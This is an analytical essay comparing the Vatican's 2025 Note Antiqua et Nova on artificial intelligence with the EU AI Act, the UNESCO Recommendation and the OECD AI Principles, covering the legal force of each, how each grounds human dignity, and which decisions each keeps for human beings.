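# Antiqua et Nova and secular AI governance: the Vatican Note compared with the EU AI Act, the UNESCO Recommendation and the OECD Principles

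## What are the four documents, and what force does each have?

*Antiqua et nova* is a document on artificial intelligence (AI) and human intelligence that the Vatican, the governing centre of the Catholic Church, published on 28 January 2025. It sets out a Christian account of human intelligence and draws from it moral guidance on building and using AI. Governments had already addressed the subject in the other three documents. The European Union enacted the AI Act, a binding law, in 2024. The member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in 2021. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy market democracies, issued its AI Principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024.

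All four texts call for human oversight, accountability and transparency, often in similar words, but they differ widely in force. A company that breaks the AI Act can be fined millions of euros. A government that neglects the UNESCO Recommendation or the OECD Principles risks some embarrassment among other governments. The Vatican Note binds its readers in conscience at most.

### The Vatican Note

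The Vatican's *Antiqua et nova* (2025) has 117 numbered paragraphs and 215 endnotes. It first describes AI, then gives a longer account of intelligence in Christian philosophy and theology that ends with an argument about what machines lack. It then sets out general ethical principles (pars. 36–48). The longest part comes next and covers ten areas: society, human relationships, the economy and work, healthcare, education, misinformation, privacy, the environment, warfare, and people's relationship with God.

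The Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith, a Vatican department, issued the Note jointly with a second department, the Dicastery for Culture and Education. Cardinal Víctor Manuel Fernández signed as prefect, or head, of the first, and Monsignor Armando Matteo as secretary of its doctrinal section. Cardinal José Tolentino de Mendonça signed as prefect of the second, and Bishop Paul Tighe as secretary of its culture section. Pope Francis approved the text at an audience on 14 January 2025 and ordered its publication.

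Antiqua et Nova is addressed above all to "those entrusted with transmitting the faith", meaning parents, teachers, pastors and bishops (paragraph 5). It is also meant for a wider public that believes technology should serve the human person and the common good, which in Catholic teaching means the social conditions that let people and groups reach their fulfilment. Lawmakers are not the main audience, but paragraph 43 offers human dignity as a test for regulators as well as developers, owners, operators and users, and paragraph 46 calls for regulatory frameworks that keep all legal entities accountable for their use of AI.

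The Note's weight for Catholics depends on its rank. A doctrinal note ranks below an encyclical, a pope's own teaching letter, such as *Magnifica Humanitas* of 2026. But the Church holds that documents of its doctrinal dicastery share in its ordinary teaching authority when the pope has expressly approved them. Under canon law, Catholics are to give a "religious submission" of intellect and will to authoritative teaching on faith and morals that is not presented as infallible. This means sincere acceptance, but not the act of faith they owe to a dogma.

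The Note's paragraphs do not all carry the same authority. When the Note restates older doctrine, such as the teaching that human dignity does not depend on a person's abilities (par. 34), the authority comes as much from the older sources as from the Note itself. Its practical judgments rest on facts that may change. The Note describes its applied discussion as "not exhaustive" (par. 49) and acknowledges that clearer distinctions between proper and improper uses of AI in education may emerge with time (par. 84). A Catholic could accept the principles and still argue, on evidence, about how much energy AI consumes or how chatbots affect pupils.

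The Note has no legal force outside the Church. It does not bind companies or states, create offences or set up a supervisory body. It is also not the law of Vatican City, which has separate AI rules.

Tolentino de Mendonça, a Portuguese cardinal and poet, is one of the Note's four signatories. He signed as head of the Dicastery for Culture and Education, which he has led since 2022. The Note is an institutional text that speaks in the name of "the Church" and relies heavily on quotations from Pope Francis. It doesn't assign any paragraph to a particular signatory, so it would be a mistake to introduce a sentence from it with "Tolentino argues".

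One has to look at Tolentino's statements under his own name to find his personal views. *Tolentino alerta que inteligência artificial pode fazer esquecer o valor humano* (2026), from the Portuguese culture site Comunidade Cultura e Arte, reports his warning on 16 September 2026 that the risk of AI lies less in what machines learn than in the possibility that people forget the human value of stories. That concern is about culture and gives little basis for inferring a position on regulation.

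### The AI Act

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. As an EU regulation, it is law in every member state without national legislation. It mainly binds providers, who develop an AI system or have one developed and put it on the market under their own name, and deployers, who use a system professionally. Providers based outside the EU must also comply if they sell into the EU market. The Act does not cover military or national-security uses.

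The EU AI Act aims for a working single market, wide uptake of "human-centric and trustworthy AI", and strong protection of health, safety and fundamental rights. It sorts AI by risk. The European Commission, the EU's executive, describes four levels of risk in its overview of the Act.

At the top are practices that the Act prohibits outright. There are now nine:

- harmful manipulation and deception
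- exploitation of people's vulnerabilities
- social scoring, which means rating people on their behaviour or character
- predicting that an individual will commit a crime
- untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases
- emotion recognition in workplaces and schools
- biometric categorisation to deduce certain protected characteristics
- real-time remote biometric identification by police in public spaces
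- generating non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material

Several of these bans have exceptions, police use of biometric identification being the best known.

The Act permits the next class, high-risk systems, only subject to specified duties. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that EU law already regulates, such as a lift or a toy, or is itself such a product (Article 6(1) and Annex I). It can also be high-risk because it serves a listed sensitive use, such as scoring exams, sorting job applications, assessing creditworthiness, examining visa applications or helping to prepare court rulings (Article 6(2) and Annex III). Providers must assess and reduce risks, use good-quality data, log activity, document the system, inform the deployer and build in human oversight.

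A third level carries only disclosure duties. People should know when they are dealing with a chatbot, and providers of generative AI must make its output identifiable as artificial. The Act adds no rules for the last level, which includes the vast majority of AI systems now in use in the EU, such as spam filters and AI-enabled video games.

The EU AI Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models, the large models on which many different products run. Their providers must follow rules on transparency and copyright, and those whose models may pose "systemic risks" must also assess and mitigate those risks. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, can request technical documentation from providers, evaluate their models, require corrections and impose fines.

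The AI Act is backed by fines. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), a newsletter for lawyers and policy specialists, gives the maximum for a prohibited practice as €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For failing to mark AI-generated output, the maximum is €15 million or 3%. This lower maximum also covers most breaches of the high-risk duties, once those duties apply.

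They do not apply yet. Under the original text, most of them would have started on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of amendments, the "AI Omnibus", and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, gave final approval on 29 June 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*. The amendments took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. According to the preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), technical standards for compliance and the national authorities meant to supervise it were both late, and the legislators judged that keeping the date would raise costs without good reason.

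The amending regulation and the Commission's overview together give the following position in early December 2026.

| Part of the AI Act | Start date | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First eight prohibitions | 2 February 2025 | Applies |
| AI literacy of staff | 2 February 2025 | Applies, in a weaker form since July 2026 |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Applies |
| Disclosure duties | 2 August 2026 | Applies |
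| Marking of output by generative systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 | Applies |
| Ninth prohibition (intimate images and child abuse material) | 2 December 2026 | Applies |
| High-risk systems in listed sensitive uses | 2 December 2027 | Not yet |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2028 | Not yet |

Two entries were only days old. The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) confirmed that the ninth prohibition took effect on 2 December. The grace period for marking the output of older generative systems ended the same day, a deadline also listed in the *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank.

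The postponement matters for any comparison with the Note because the delayed sections contain the Act's most detailed provisions on human oversight and on the responsibilities of providers and deployers. A bank that uses AI to score loan applicants has no duty under those sections until December 2027. Under the European Parliament and Council's amended text, a provider that lawfully placed even one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date may keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as its design does not change significantly. This exemption ends on 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities.

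The amendments changed some of the Act's substance as well as its dates. The original Act required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. They must now "take measures to support" it, but they need not guarantee any particular level for any individual. The Commission may also now limit some high-risk duties where other product-safety law already gives equal protection. The amendments tightened the Act by adding the ninth prohibition, which covers systems built to produce the forbidden material. It also covers systems that foreseeably and reproducibly produce such material, if the provider has not put reasonable safeguards in place.

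### The UNESCO Recommendation

UNESCO's member states, 193 of them at the time, adopted the Recommendation in November 2021. It addresses governments first but also guides companies, researchers and everyone else involved in an AI system's life cycle. Its purpose is to give states a common ethical basis for their own laws and policies.

A UNESCO recommendation creates only procedural obligations. UNESCO's constitution requires member states to submit it to their competent national authorities and report on what they have done about it. A recommendation is not a treaty, and states face no penalty for departing from it, so a government can meet its formal duties while changing very little.

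The text moves from the general to the specific. It starts from four values:

- human rights, fundamental freedoms and human dignity
- a flourishing environment and ecosystems
- diversity and inclusiveness
- peaceful, just and interconnected societies

The UNESCO Recommendation then sets out ten principles. The three closest to the Note's concerns are human oversight and determination, transparency and explainability, and responsibility and accountability. The others cover proportionality and doing no harm, safety and security, fairness, sustainability, privacy, public awareness and literacy, and adaptive governance that includes many parties.

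The Recommendation then covers eleven policy areas: ethical impact assessment, the governance of AI, data, international development, the environment, gender, culture, education and research, communication and information, the economy and labour, and health. Several of these closely match subjects in the second half of the Note, although that half has no section on gender and the Recommendation has none on war or God.

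UNESCO has built two tools to help governments act on the Recommendation. The Readiness Assessment Methodology is a set of questions a country uses to examine its laws, institutions, skills and infrastructure. The Ethical Impact Assessment examines a single project, such as a public body's planned purchase of an AI system. About fifty countries had begun a readiness assessment by 2024, a respectable number for a voluntary exercise. But an assessment mostly shows where a country has gaps, and it is weak evidence that anyone has closed them.

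The United States, home to many of the leading AI developers, was not a member of UNESCO at the time of the vote. It rejoined in 2023, but in July 2025 it announced that it would leave again at the end of December 2026.

### The OECD Principles

OECD governments adopted the Principles in May 2019, making them the oldest of the four documents. Like the UNESCO text, they are formally a recommendation and have no legal force. The OECD expects governments that adhere to such a recommendation to do their utmost to carry it out, and it tracks their policies and publishes the results.

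The text is short. Five principles apply to all "AI actors", a term for the organisations and individuals that develop, deploy or operate AI:

1. inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being
2. respect for human rights, democratic values (fairness and privacy among them) and the rule of law
3. transparency and explainability
4. robustness, security and safety
5. accountability

Five recommendations to governments accompany them, on research investment, the wider conditions for AI development, the policy environment, skills and jobs, and international cooperation.

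Ministers revised the OECD Principles in May 2024, after generative AI had spread widely. They kept the five principles and changed the detail under them. The new version refers to misinformation and to uses of a system outside its intended purpose. It calls for mechanisms to override, repair or safely decommission a system that threatens undue harm. It also gives more attention to environmental sustainability and urges governments to make their AI rules work together.

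At the time of that revision, 47 jurisdictions adhered to the Principles, including the European Union. They are far fewer than UNESCO's member states, but they include most of the large Western economies. In June 2019 the G20 countries also endorsed principles drawn from the OECD text. Follow-up work continues, and in May 2026 the European Commission announced a collaboration with the OECD on monitoring national AI strategies and investment.

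Perhaps the clearest sign of influence is that the AI Act's definition of an "AI system" closely follows the OECD's. This definition determines what the Act covers, so wording from a voluntary standard now helps determine whether a company can be fined.

### Secular documents in the Note's endnotes

The Note draws little on the official texts about AI that were available by January 2025. None of the 215 endnotes in the Vatican press office's edition cites the AI Act, the UNESCO Recommendation or the OECD Principles. Most refer to Pope Francis, earlier popes, the Second Vatican Council of the 1960s, Scripture, and theologians such as Augustine and Thomas Aquinas. The endnotes also cite a few secular writers, including Alan Turing and Hannah Arendt.

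Antiqua et Nova cites recent documents from the United Nations system in two endnotes. Note 152 quotes UNESCO's 2023 guidance on generative AI in education and research, on the worry that students may end up "writing without thinking". Note 173 quotes a December 2023 interim report by the UN's AI Advisory Body, a group of experts, on ways AI could help against climate change. Antiqua et Nova uses both documents for observations about what AI does or might do, and takes no rule from either.

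Endnote 94, which supports the call for accountability in paragraph 46, addresses regulation more directly. It cites a 2023 address in which Pope Francis welcomed "the efforts of international organizations to regulate these technologies" and saw growing agreement on values such as inclusion, transparency, security and privacy. The endnote does not name any organisation or instrument.

The Note more likely leaves out the three secular texts because of its intended readers than out of ignorance. Those readers, named in paragraph 5, include parents and pastors, who have little use for a reference to Annex III of the AI Act. Ignorance is unlikely because the Note appeared five days before the Act's first prohibitions began to apply. The Holy See, the Church's central authority in international relations, also took no part in adopting the three texts. It is an observer at UNESCO rather than a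 member, and belongs to neither the OECD nor the European Union.

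## Why should AI serve people, according to each document?

All four documents say AI should serve people, but only Antiqua et Nova argues for this at length. The three secular texts take the worth of persons from existing law, such as the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948. The Vatican Note begins with the more basic question of what human intelligence is.

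### The Vatican's argument

Antiqua et Nova begins its argument by objecting to how AI researchers define "intelligence". They define it by function, so a system counts as intelligent if it gives the right kind of output, however it gets there (pars. 10–12). The Note's example is the Turing Test, which a machine passes if people cannot tell its behaviour from a human being's. The Note describes human intelligence as a faculty of the whole person (pars. 13–29).

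Much of the Note's description of human intelligence comes from Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian. Aquinas distinguished *intellectus*, the direct grasp of a truth, from *ratio*, the step-by-step reasoning that leads to a judgement, and held that one intelligence works in both ways. In the Note's account, soul and body form a single nature, and the mind does not normally know anything without the body (pars. 16–17). People also think with and through one another (par. 18), and their thinking seeks truth, which for a Christian ultimately means God (pars. 21–23). Everyday examples of this intelligence include an artisan who sees a shape in raw material and a friend who knows the right word to say (par. 27).

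*Antiqua et Nova* concludes that AI can perform tasks but cannot think, because it has no body, no real relationships and no openness to truth (pars. 12 and 30–33). It allows people to speak of machines "thinking", but says they should make clear that they mean calculation (note 12). It calls AI a product of human intelligence rather than an artificial form of it (par. 35).

Antiqua et Nova warns in paragraph 34 that people who get used to treating intelligence as the performance of tasks may begin to value each other for the tasks they can perform. The Vatican holds instead that a person's worth comes from "being created in the image of God", so an unborn child and an unconscious patient have it too.

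Antiqua et Nova argues that only a human being is a moral agent, someone who chooses freely, accepts the consequences and can follow conscience (par. 39). People design AI systems and decide what they are for, so the moral questions about AI are questions about people. Every use of AI is therefore judged by human dignity and the common good (pars. 42–43). This test applies to a system's purpose, the means it employs and the view of the human person behind it. A hiring tool with an honest purpose and clean data might still fail if it treats applicants as nothing more than their predicted output.

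*Antiqua et Nova* treats rational capacity as part of human nature, "whether exercised well or poorly" (par. 15). Human worth therefore doesn't depend on using one's intelligence, and an unconscious patient keeps it. The document's long account of intelligence mainly supports a separate, narrower claim, that machines are not moral agents.

The Note also uses the word "functionalist" loosely. In the philosophy of mind, functionalism is the view that a mental state is defined by the role it plays, whatever it is made of. Valuing people by their usefulness is a different view, and a philosopher can accept the first while rejecting the second. The Note warns in paragraph 34 that thinking in the first way may encourage the second. This is a plausible psychological claim, but it is not an argument against functionalism about the mind.

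### The AI Act's grounds

The European Union can pass laws only where its treaties allow, and they give it no general power to protect human dignity. The *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) therefore opens by citing two articles of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union as its legal basis. Article 114 lets the EU harmonise national laws so that the single market works. Article 16 concerns personal data and supports only the Act's rules on certain police uses of AI, such as remote biometric identification.

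The recitals of the EU AI Act, the numbered reasons at the start of the law, include a market argument. Some member states were already exploring their own AI rules, and different national rules could have split the EU market (recital 3).

Formally, the EU bans social scoring partly so that AI products can cross borders. Article 114 TFEU provides the power to legislate, but much of the Act's moral content comes from the Charter of Fundamental Rights, which binds the EU's legislators and declares human dignity inviolable in its first article. Recital 6 of the Act calls for AI to be "human-centric" and to "serve as a tool for people", with human well-being as the ultimate aim. Recital 28 justifies the prohibitions on the ground that manipulation, exploitation and social control contradict respect for human dignity, among other values.

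The July 2026 amendment, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), similarly separates its legal basis from its justification. Its only legal basis is Article 114, but it justifies the new ban on sexual imagery by citing victims' dignity and the Charter's first article (recitals 11 and 14).

Neither the Act nor the Charter explains where dignity comes from. When the Charter's drafters met in 2000, France objected to a mention of Europe's religious heritage. The final English text refers instead to "spiritual and moral heritage", though the German version kept a word for "religious".

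Albayrakoglu and Aydin (2026), in *Semantic Alignment Between Normative Theories of Ethics*, tried to identify the Act's moral theory. They used eight language models to measure how close the Act is in meaning to encyclopedia descriptions of virtue ethics, duty-based ethics and consequentialism, which judges actions by their results. Duty-based ethics was closest in all eight. This is weak evidence about the legislators' reasons, since a statute consists largely of duties and would probably resemble duty-based ethics whatever its purpose.

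One review of legal scholarship describes the Act as a hybrid that states its aims in terms of rights but works by managing risk. In practice, the Act imposes no specific requirements on a spam filter because little can go wrong, while the Note's test of dignity "remains valid for every application" (par. 43).

### UNESCO's and the OECD's grounds

The preamble to UNESCO's *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2021) begins with AI's effects on societies, ecosystems and human lives, "including the human mind". Member states wanted innovation to "anchor AI technologies in human rights and fundamental freedoms". Paragraph 13 bases all human rights on the "inviolable and inherent dignity of every human", which it explains as the intrinsic and equal worth of each individual.

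The UNESCO Recommendation comes very close to paragraph 34 of the Note in treating human worth as inherent. It doesn't explain why people have this worth, and the states that adopted it, including France, Iran and China, could hardly have agreed on an explanation.

The OECD's grounds are more economic. The preamble to its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) cites the Universal Declaration and the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, but also the OECD's own texts on online commerce, the digital economy and the productivity of small firms. The Principles list dignity among other values, including freedom, autonomy and privacy.

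In a report on how governments had used the Principles, the OECD (2024) described their aim as fostering "innovation and trust in AI" while ensuring respect for human rights and democratic values. People are slow to adopt technology they distrust, so AI that treats them badly will spread less well. The OECD's case for serving people is therefore partly practical, whereas the Vatican's does not depend on whether serving people is good for business.

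### Do Catholic teaching and EU law share a view of the person?

The Hungarian scholars Török and Darabos (2025), in *Aligned in Human Dignity?*, think that papal teaching and EU law align on human dignity, within limits. They compared Pope Francis's encyclicals and speeches on four practices with three EU laws: the AI Act, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms. They did not discuss the Note, which had appeared only a month before their article.

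- **Profiling.** The GDPR gives people a right, with exceptions, not to face significant decisions made by automated means alone. Török and Darabos reason that accuracy rules would have been enough if legislators had worried only about errors. A general right to refuse implies that a person is always more than their data. Francis made the same point, and paragraph 94 of the Note quotes him against identifying a person "with a set of data".
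- **Prediction.** The AI Act bans predicting that someone will commit a crime from profiling or personality traits alone. The article reads this as protection for the freedom to act differently from one's past. Francis likewise warned against using past behaviour to deny people the chance to change.
- **Human intervention.** EU law requires human involvement in some automated decisions, and the article argues that only another person can take in the whole reality of someone's case.
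- **Manipulation.** The AI Act's ban on subliminal and deceptive techniques protects the process of thinking as well as its results. Francis feared that AI would steer people's choices without their knowledge.

Török and Darabos claim a parallel and no direct influence. They add that American and Chinese regulation shows no similar view of the person.

The parallel between the rules is convincing, but the parallel between the reasons is less so, because EU legislators also gave more ordinary reasons. In Recital 31 they object to social scoring because it may discriminate against groups and exclude them, and they base the ban on crime prediction on the presumption of innocence. The GDPR's right also has exceptions for explicit consent and contractual necessity. Those exceptions fit a personal interest, which a person can waive, better than a truth about human nature. Török and Darabos themselves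 acknowledge that democracy and legal responsibility are also reasons to prefer human decision-makers.

Pope Leo XIV has since expressed the same central idea in his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, which says that human beings exceed "their data profiles and any possible technical simulation". He called this conviction Christianity's most original contribution to the debate on AI, according to the USCCB's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* (2026). If Török and Darabos are right, EU law already reflected the conviction itself. The specifically Christian part is Leo's reason for it, that God calls people to a fullness of life which they find in relationship and in giving themselves to others.

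Trębski (2025), in *Ethical Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of the Catholic Church*, drew a wider comparison, setting papal teaching beside the AI Act and the UNESCO Recommendation. Trębski, who teaches at Trnava University in Slovakia, found broad agreement on how people should design and use AI. The abstract also promises divergences, but the article never lists them one by one. They appear as points that the Church stresses more heavily:

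- the rejection of autonomous weapons
- the dignity of work and social justice
- the call to universal fraternity
- the belief that only human beings have a spiritual and immortal soul

The AI Act does not address weapons because it excludes military uses, which recital 24 leaves to public international law, so the gap reflects the Act's scope at least as much as its values. The Note's appeal to the soul, by contrast, is a real disagreement about why AI should serve people, or at least a claim that no secular text could affirm.

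It is also in tension with Trębski's claim that the Catholic framework is "universally applicable". A reader who does not believe in souls can accept the practical advice, such as audits for bias and a doctor's final responsibility for treatment, but needs another reason for it. Trębski supplies one by opening the article with four principles from secular medical ethics (autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm and justice) and reaching much of the same advice from them.

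### Agreement on rights without agreement on reasons

Jacques Maritain, a French Catholic philosopher and follower of Aquinas, described this situation in the 1940s. In 1947 UNESCO asked thinkers from many traditions what human rights rest on, and Maritain wrote the introduction to the volume of replies. In it he recounts a meeting at which someone was amazed that champions of violently opposed ideologies had agreed on a list of rights. They replied that they did agree, but "on condition that no one asks us why".

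Maritain thought such practical agreement was possible and worth having, but he also thought the reasons behind it mattered. He warned that liberals, communists and Christians might write identical lists of rights and still apply them differently, because each group would rank and limit the rights according to its own highest value.

The texts on AI fit the first half of Maritain's account well. The Vatican calls human rights "an important point of convergence" (par. 34), and the Vatican, UNESCO and the EU all object to social scoring without sharing a theology. The second half of his account suggests looking for disagreement in borderline cases of who counts as a person, and in cases where one good has to give way to another.

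### Where the grounds change the conclusion

Paragraph 34 of the Note includes unborn children among those with full dignity. Article 1 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, on which UNESCO and the OECD both draw, describes human beings as "born free and equal". EU member states disagree about abortion, and the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights does not settle at what point in life its protection begins.

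This affects, for example, the software that some fertility clinics use to rank embryos by their chance of producing a pregnancy. Under EU law, the main questions are whether such software is safe and accurate. On the Vatican's premises, the software is objectionable however accurate it is, because it ranks beings of equal worth by their prospects. The Note does not discuss embryo ranking, but this conclusion follows from paragraph 34 and from the Church's older rejection of in vitro fertilisation.

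The EU's new ban on intimate images protects people from depictions they did not agree to. Legislators treated the ban as a limit on free expression and business that needed justifying, so they exempted consensual images and unrealistic ones (recitals 12 and 14). The Vatican asks people not to share images that "debase the goodness and intimacy of human sexuality" (par. 89), and consent may not be enough to meet that standard. Both positions appeal to dignity, but in this part of EU law dignity largely means control over one's own image, while the Vatican holds that a person can offend against their own dignity.

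The Note warns people against the idolatry of turning to AI for the meaning that only God can give (pars. 104–107). It says AI may tempt them more than the idols of Scripture did, because AI seems to answer. The secular texts contain no equivalent warning, and a state that protects freedom of religion could hardly enforce one.

Suppose a contented adult consults a chatbot every day as an oracle and comes to no harm. The AI Act's ban on manipulation would not apply, because it requires significant harm or the likelihood of it (recital 29), but the Vatican would still see a grave wrong. Part of the Vatican's warning also makes sense in secular terms. Paragraph 105 of Antiqua et Nova ends with humanity "enslaved to its own work", and many non-believers share that fear about dependence on machines.

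**Economic growth.** The AI Act aims at "boosting innovation and employment" and making the EU a leader in the uptake of trustworthy AI (recital 2). The OECD includes inclusive growth in its first principle. The Vatican accepts that AI can raise productivity and create jobs (par. 66), but it warns of a world in which "the cost of humanity must be cut" (par. 68). It also says that technical advances are not true progress when they worsen inequality and conflict (par. 54).

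The documents differ in how they rank goods, as Maritain would have predicted, but the difference is easy to overstate. The AI Act also names human well-being as its ultimate aim, and the OECD Principles call for inclusive growth. The difference appears when goods conflict. Cost was one reason for the 2026 delay to the AI Act's high-risk duties, and legislators ordinarily weigh protection against cost. Under Antiqua et Nova, dignity and the common good "must never be violated for the sake of efficiency" (par. 54). Someone applying this rule would first ask whether anyone's dignity suffers during the delay. If so, savings for companies could not justify it. The rule does not settle whether a sixteen-month delay is a violation.

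### Does the argument depend on AI staying narrow?

Antiqua et Nova, published in January 2025, describes AI as mostly "narrow", meaning that each system handles a limited function such as translating, classifying images or answering questions (par. 8). It treats artificial general intelligence, a single system able to do any intellectual task a person can, as an aspiration (par. 9). The description of AI as mostly narrow was already dated when the Note was published, because general-purpose models, which the AI Act already covered, could translate, classify images and answer questions.

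Some of the Note's claims could weaken if AI improved. In paragraph 32, the Note says only that AI cannot "currently" replicate moral discernment. Its argument in paragraph 31 relies on AI lacking a physical body, which is less clearly true of a robot that learns by moving around. Its claims about human worth would not weaken, because paragraph 34 does not make worth depend on outperforming a machine. The warning against idolatry would, if anything, become stronger.

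In a footnote, Antiqua et Nova defends the claim that only humans are moral agents. Even if a future general AI "were to appear truly intelligent", it would "remain functional in nature" (note 10). On this view, better performance cannot give an AI a mind, because performance is not what makes human intelligence special.

The trouble with this answer is that nothing a machine did could count against it. People credit one another with thought largely because of what they say and do. If the same evidence counts for nothing in a machine, there must be some other difference between humans and machines, which for the Vatican is the spiritual soul (par. 17). Aquinas argued that the soul is spiritual because the mind grasps universal ideas, such as triangularity as opposed to a particular triangle, and no bodily organ could do so. The Note adopts his conclusion without arguing for it, so a reader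 who thinks that the human mind is the working of a brain has no reason to accept note 10.

Thomas Banchoff of Georgetown University, a sympathetic critic writing in the Catholic magazine Commonweal in 2025, called the belief that computers might become conscious an article of faith and found the Christian view compatible with the best scientific evidence. But he granted that the gulf between humans and machines might close if science one day explained consciousness and free will in material terms and engineers reproduced them in machines.

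In that case people would keep their dignity, but the Vatican would need a new argument for treating such a machine purely as a tool. The EU AI Act would need one too, since it calls AI a "tool for people" in recital 6 and doesn't explain why AI could never be anything more.

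## Which decisions must stay with a human being?

Antiqua et Nova reserves two kinds of decision for people, however good the machine is: how to treat a patient and whether to kill someone. The AI Act reserves very few, and lets companies and public bodies automate most decisions in high-risk areas if a competent person can monitor the system and intervene. UNESCO is closer to the Vatican on life-and-death decisions, while the OECD asks only for oversight that suits the context.

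### What the Note keeps for people

The Note's general rule is that AI "should assist, not replace, human judgment" (par. 70). The phrase comes from a passage on work and reads more as an aim than a prohibition. Paragraph 74 is stricter, stating that decisions about a patient's treatment "must always remain with the human person" and that medical staff should never delegate them to AI. On killing, paragraph 100 quotes Pope Francis: "No machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being."

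Both rules rest on the Vatican's claim that only persons are moral agents. If a machine cannot take responsibility, nobody has really made a decision when a machine settles the matter, and making the machine more accurate does not change that.

The rule on treatment is hard to apply. Some insulin pumps measure a patient's blood sugar and adjust the dose overnight without anyone approving each change. Read literally, paragraph 74 forbids such a pump if it runs on AI. A more sensible reading is that the doctor and patient made the decision when they chose the pump and set its limits. But a hospital could use the same reasoning to let a system choose the drugs for a whole ward, which the Vatican surely means to exclude. The Note gives no test for distinguishing the two cases.

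### What the AI Act requires of an overseer

Article 14 of the AI Act is mainly a rule about design. The current text (European Commission, *Article 14*) requires providers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. This oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) point out in *Better together?* that the Act does not explicitly make human autonomy a purpose of oversight, although the EU's earlier ethics guidelines did.

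The system must enable its overseers to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate". For a recruiter using a tool that sorts job applications, they would mean roughly this:

- (a) Understand what the tool can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice faults, such as a sudden run of rejections for people with career breaks.
- (b) Stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. This is the only cognitive bias that the Act names.
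- (c) Interpret the output correctly. A score of 71 could be a probability, a ranking or a percentage of matched keywords, and the recruiter has to know which.
- (d) Disregard, override or reverse the output, for example by interviewing someone the tool rejected, or decide not to use the tool at all.
- (e) Intervene in the tool's operation or halt it safely with a stop button or something similar. This matters more for a system that controls a gas network than for one that sorts CVs.

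These are all abilities. A provider can supply every one of them to a recruiter who then accepts each recommendation unread.

The deployer's duties partly fill that gap. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires an employer using the tool to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The employer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the tool and keep its logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think the tool presents a risk even when staff use it as instructed, it must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend use. But Article 26 also leaves the deployer free to organise its resources, and the Act sets no limit on how many applications one recruiter may oversee in an hour.

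The Act requires a human decision in a few cases. When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This rule does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers the double check disproportionate. Police who use such a system to search recorded footage may not base a decision with adverse legal effects on its output alone.

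EU officials once described something much closer to the Vatican's position. *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal* (Griesel and Matschak, 2025) traces the idea of oversight through the Commission's earlier policy papers. Under a 2021 plan, AI would support diagnosis and treatment, but a human physician would make the final decision on whether and how to treat. The plan also ruled out AI as a stand-alone decision-maker in law enforcement, migration and asylum. Article 14 contains neither rule. It requires oversight to be "commensurate with the risks", the system's autonomy and its context, so the amount of human involvement can vary from one hospital or border post to the next.

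### UNESCO and the OECD

UNESCO calls for "final human determination" where a decision may be irreversible, hard to reverse or a matter of life and death (par. 26). People may choose to rely on AI in limited contexts because it works well, but the choice must remain theirs (par. 36). This approach suits the insulin pump better than the Note's does, since it allows people to hand over a task knowingly and within limits.

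UNESCO's rule on life-and-death decisions is a little looser than the Vatican's. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary, people should not cede such decisions to AI "as a rule", which leaves room for exceptions. But the two documents nearly agree on medicine. The Recommendation's chapter on health asks states to ensure that human beings always make the final decision on diagnosis and treatment, with AI assisting.

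The OECD Principles do not list any decisions that must stay with a human being. Under Principle 1.2, those who build and run AI should provide safeguards "such as capacity for human agency and oversight", suited to the context and the state of the art. The 2019 version used the phrase "human determination", which suggests that a person makes the decision. Oversight is weaker, because a person can oversee a decision that a machine makes. Principle 1.4 adds that, where appropriate, it should be possible to override or shut down a harmful system.

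The Vatican worries that such control may not last, because people's ability to keep AI systems serving human purposes "may effectively diminish" as the systems become better at learning on their own (par. 45). The Note calls this a critical question but does not pursue it. The AI Act and the OECD at least propose something practical, but a stop button helps only if someone notices the problem in time and the system stops.

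### A hospital that ranks emergency patients

Suppose an AI system ranks forty people waiting in an emergency department by urgency, using their symptoms, pulse, age and medical records. It places a 79-year-old woman with vague stomach pain twenty-third. The nurse who sees the list thinks the woman looks worse than that.

The AI Act treats this system as high-risk. The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a guide to the Act's listed uses, includes systems that prioritise emergency patients without clinically assessing or diagnosing them. A system that does either would probably count as a medical device and come under the Act's rules for regulated products instead.

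Once the high-risk duties apply, the nurse must be able to understand the ranking and move the woman up. The hospital must have given her the training and authority to do so. If staff find that the system regularly underrates older patients, the hospital must report the risk and stop using the system. The Act does not require the nurse to approve every place on the list. If she never looks as far as number twenty-three, the system's ranking stands, and the hospital may still have complied. The EU's data protection law could give the patient separate grounds to object to a decision that no person took part in.

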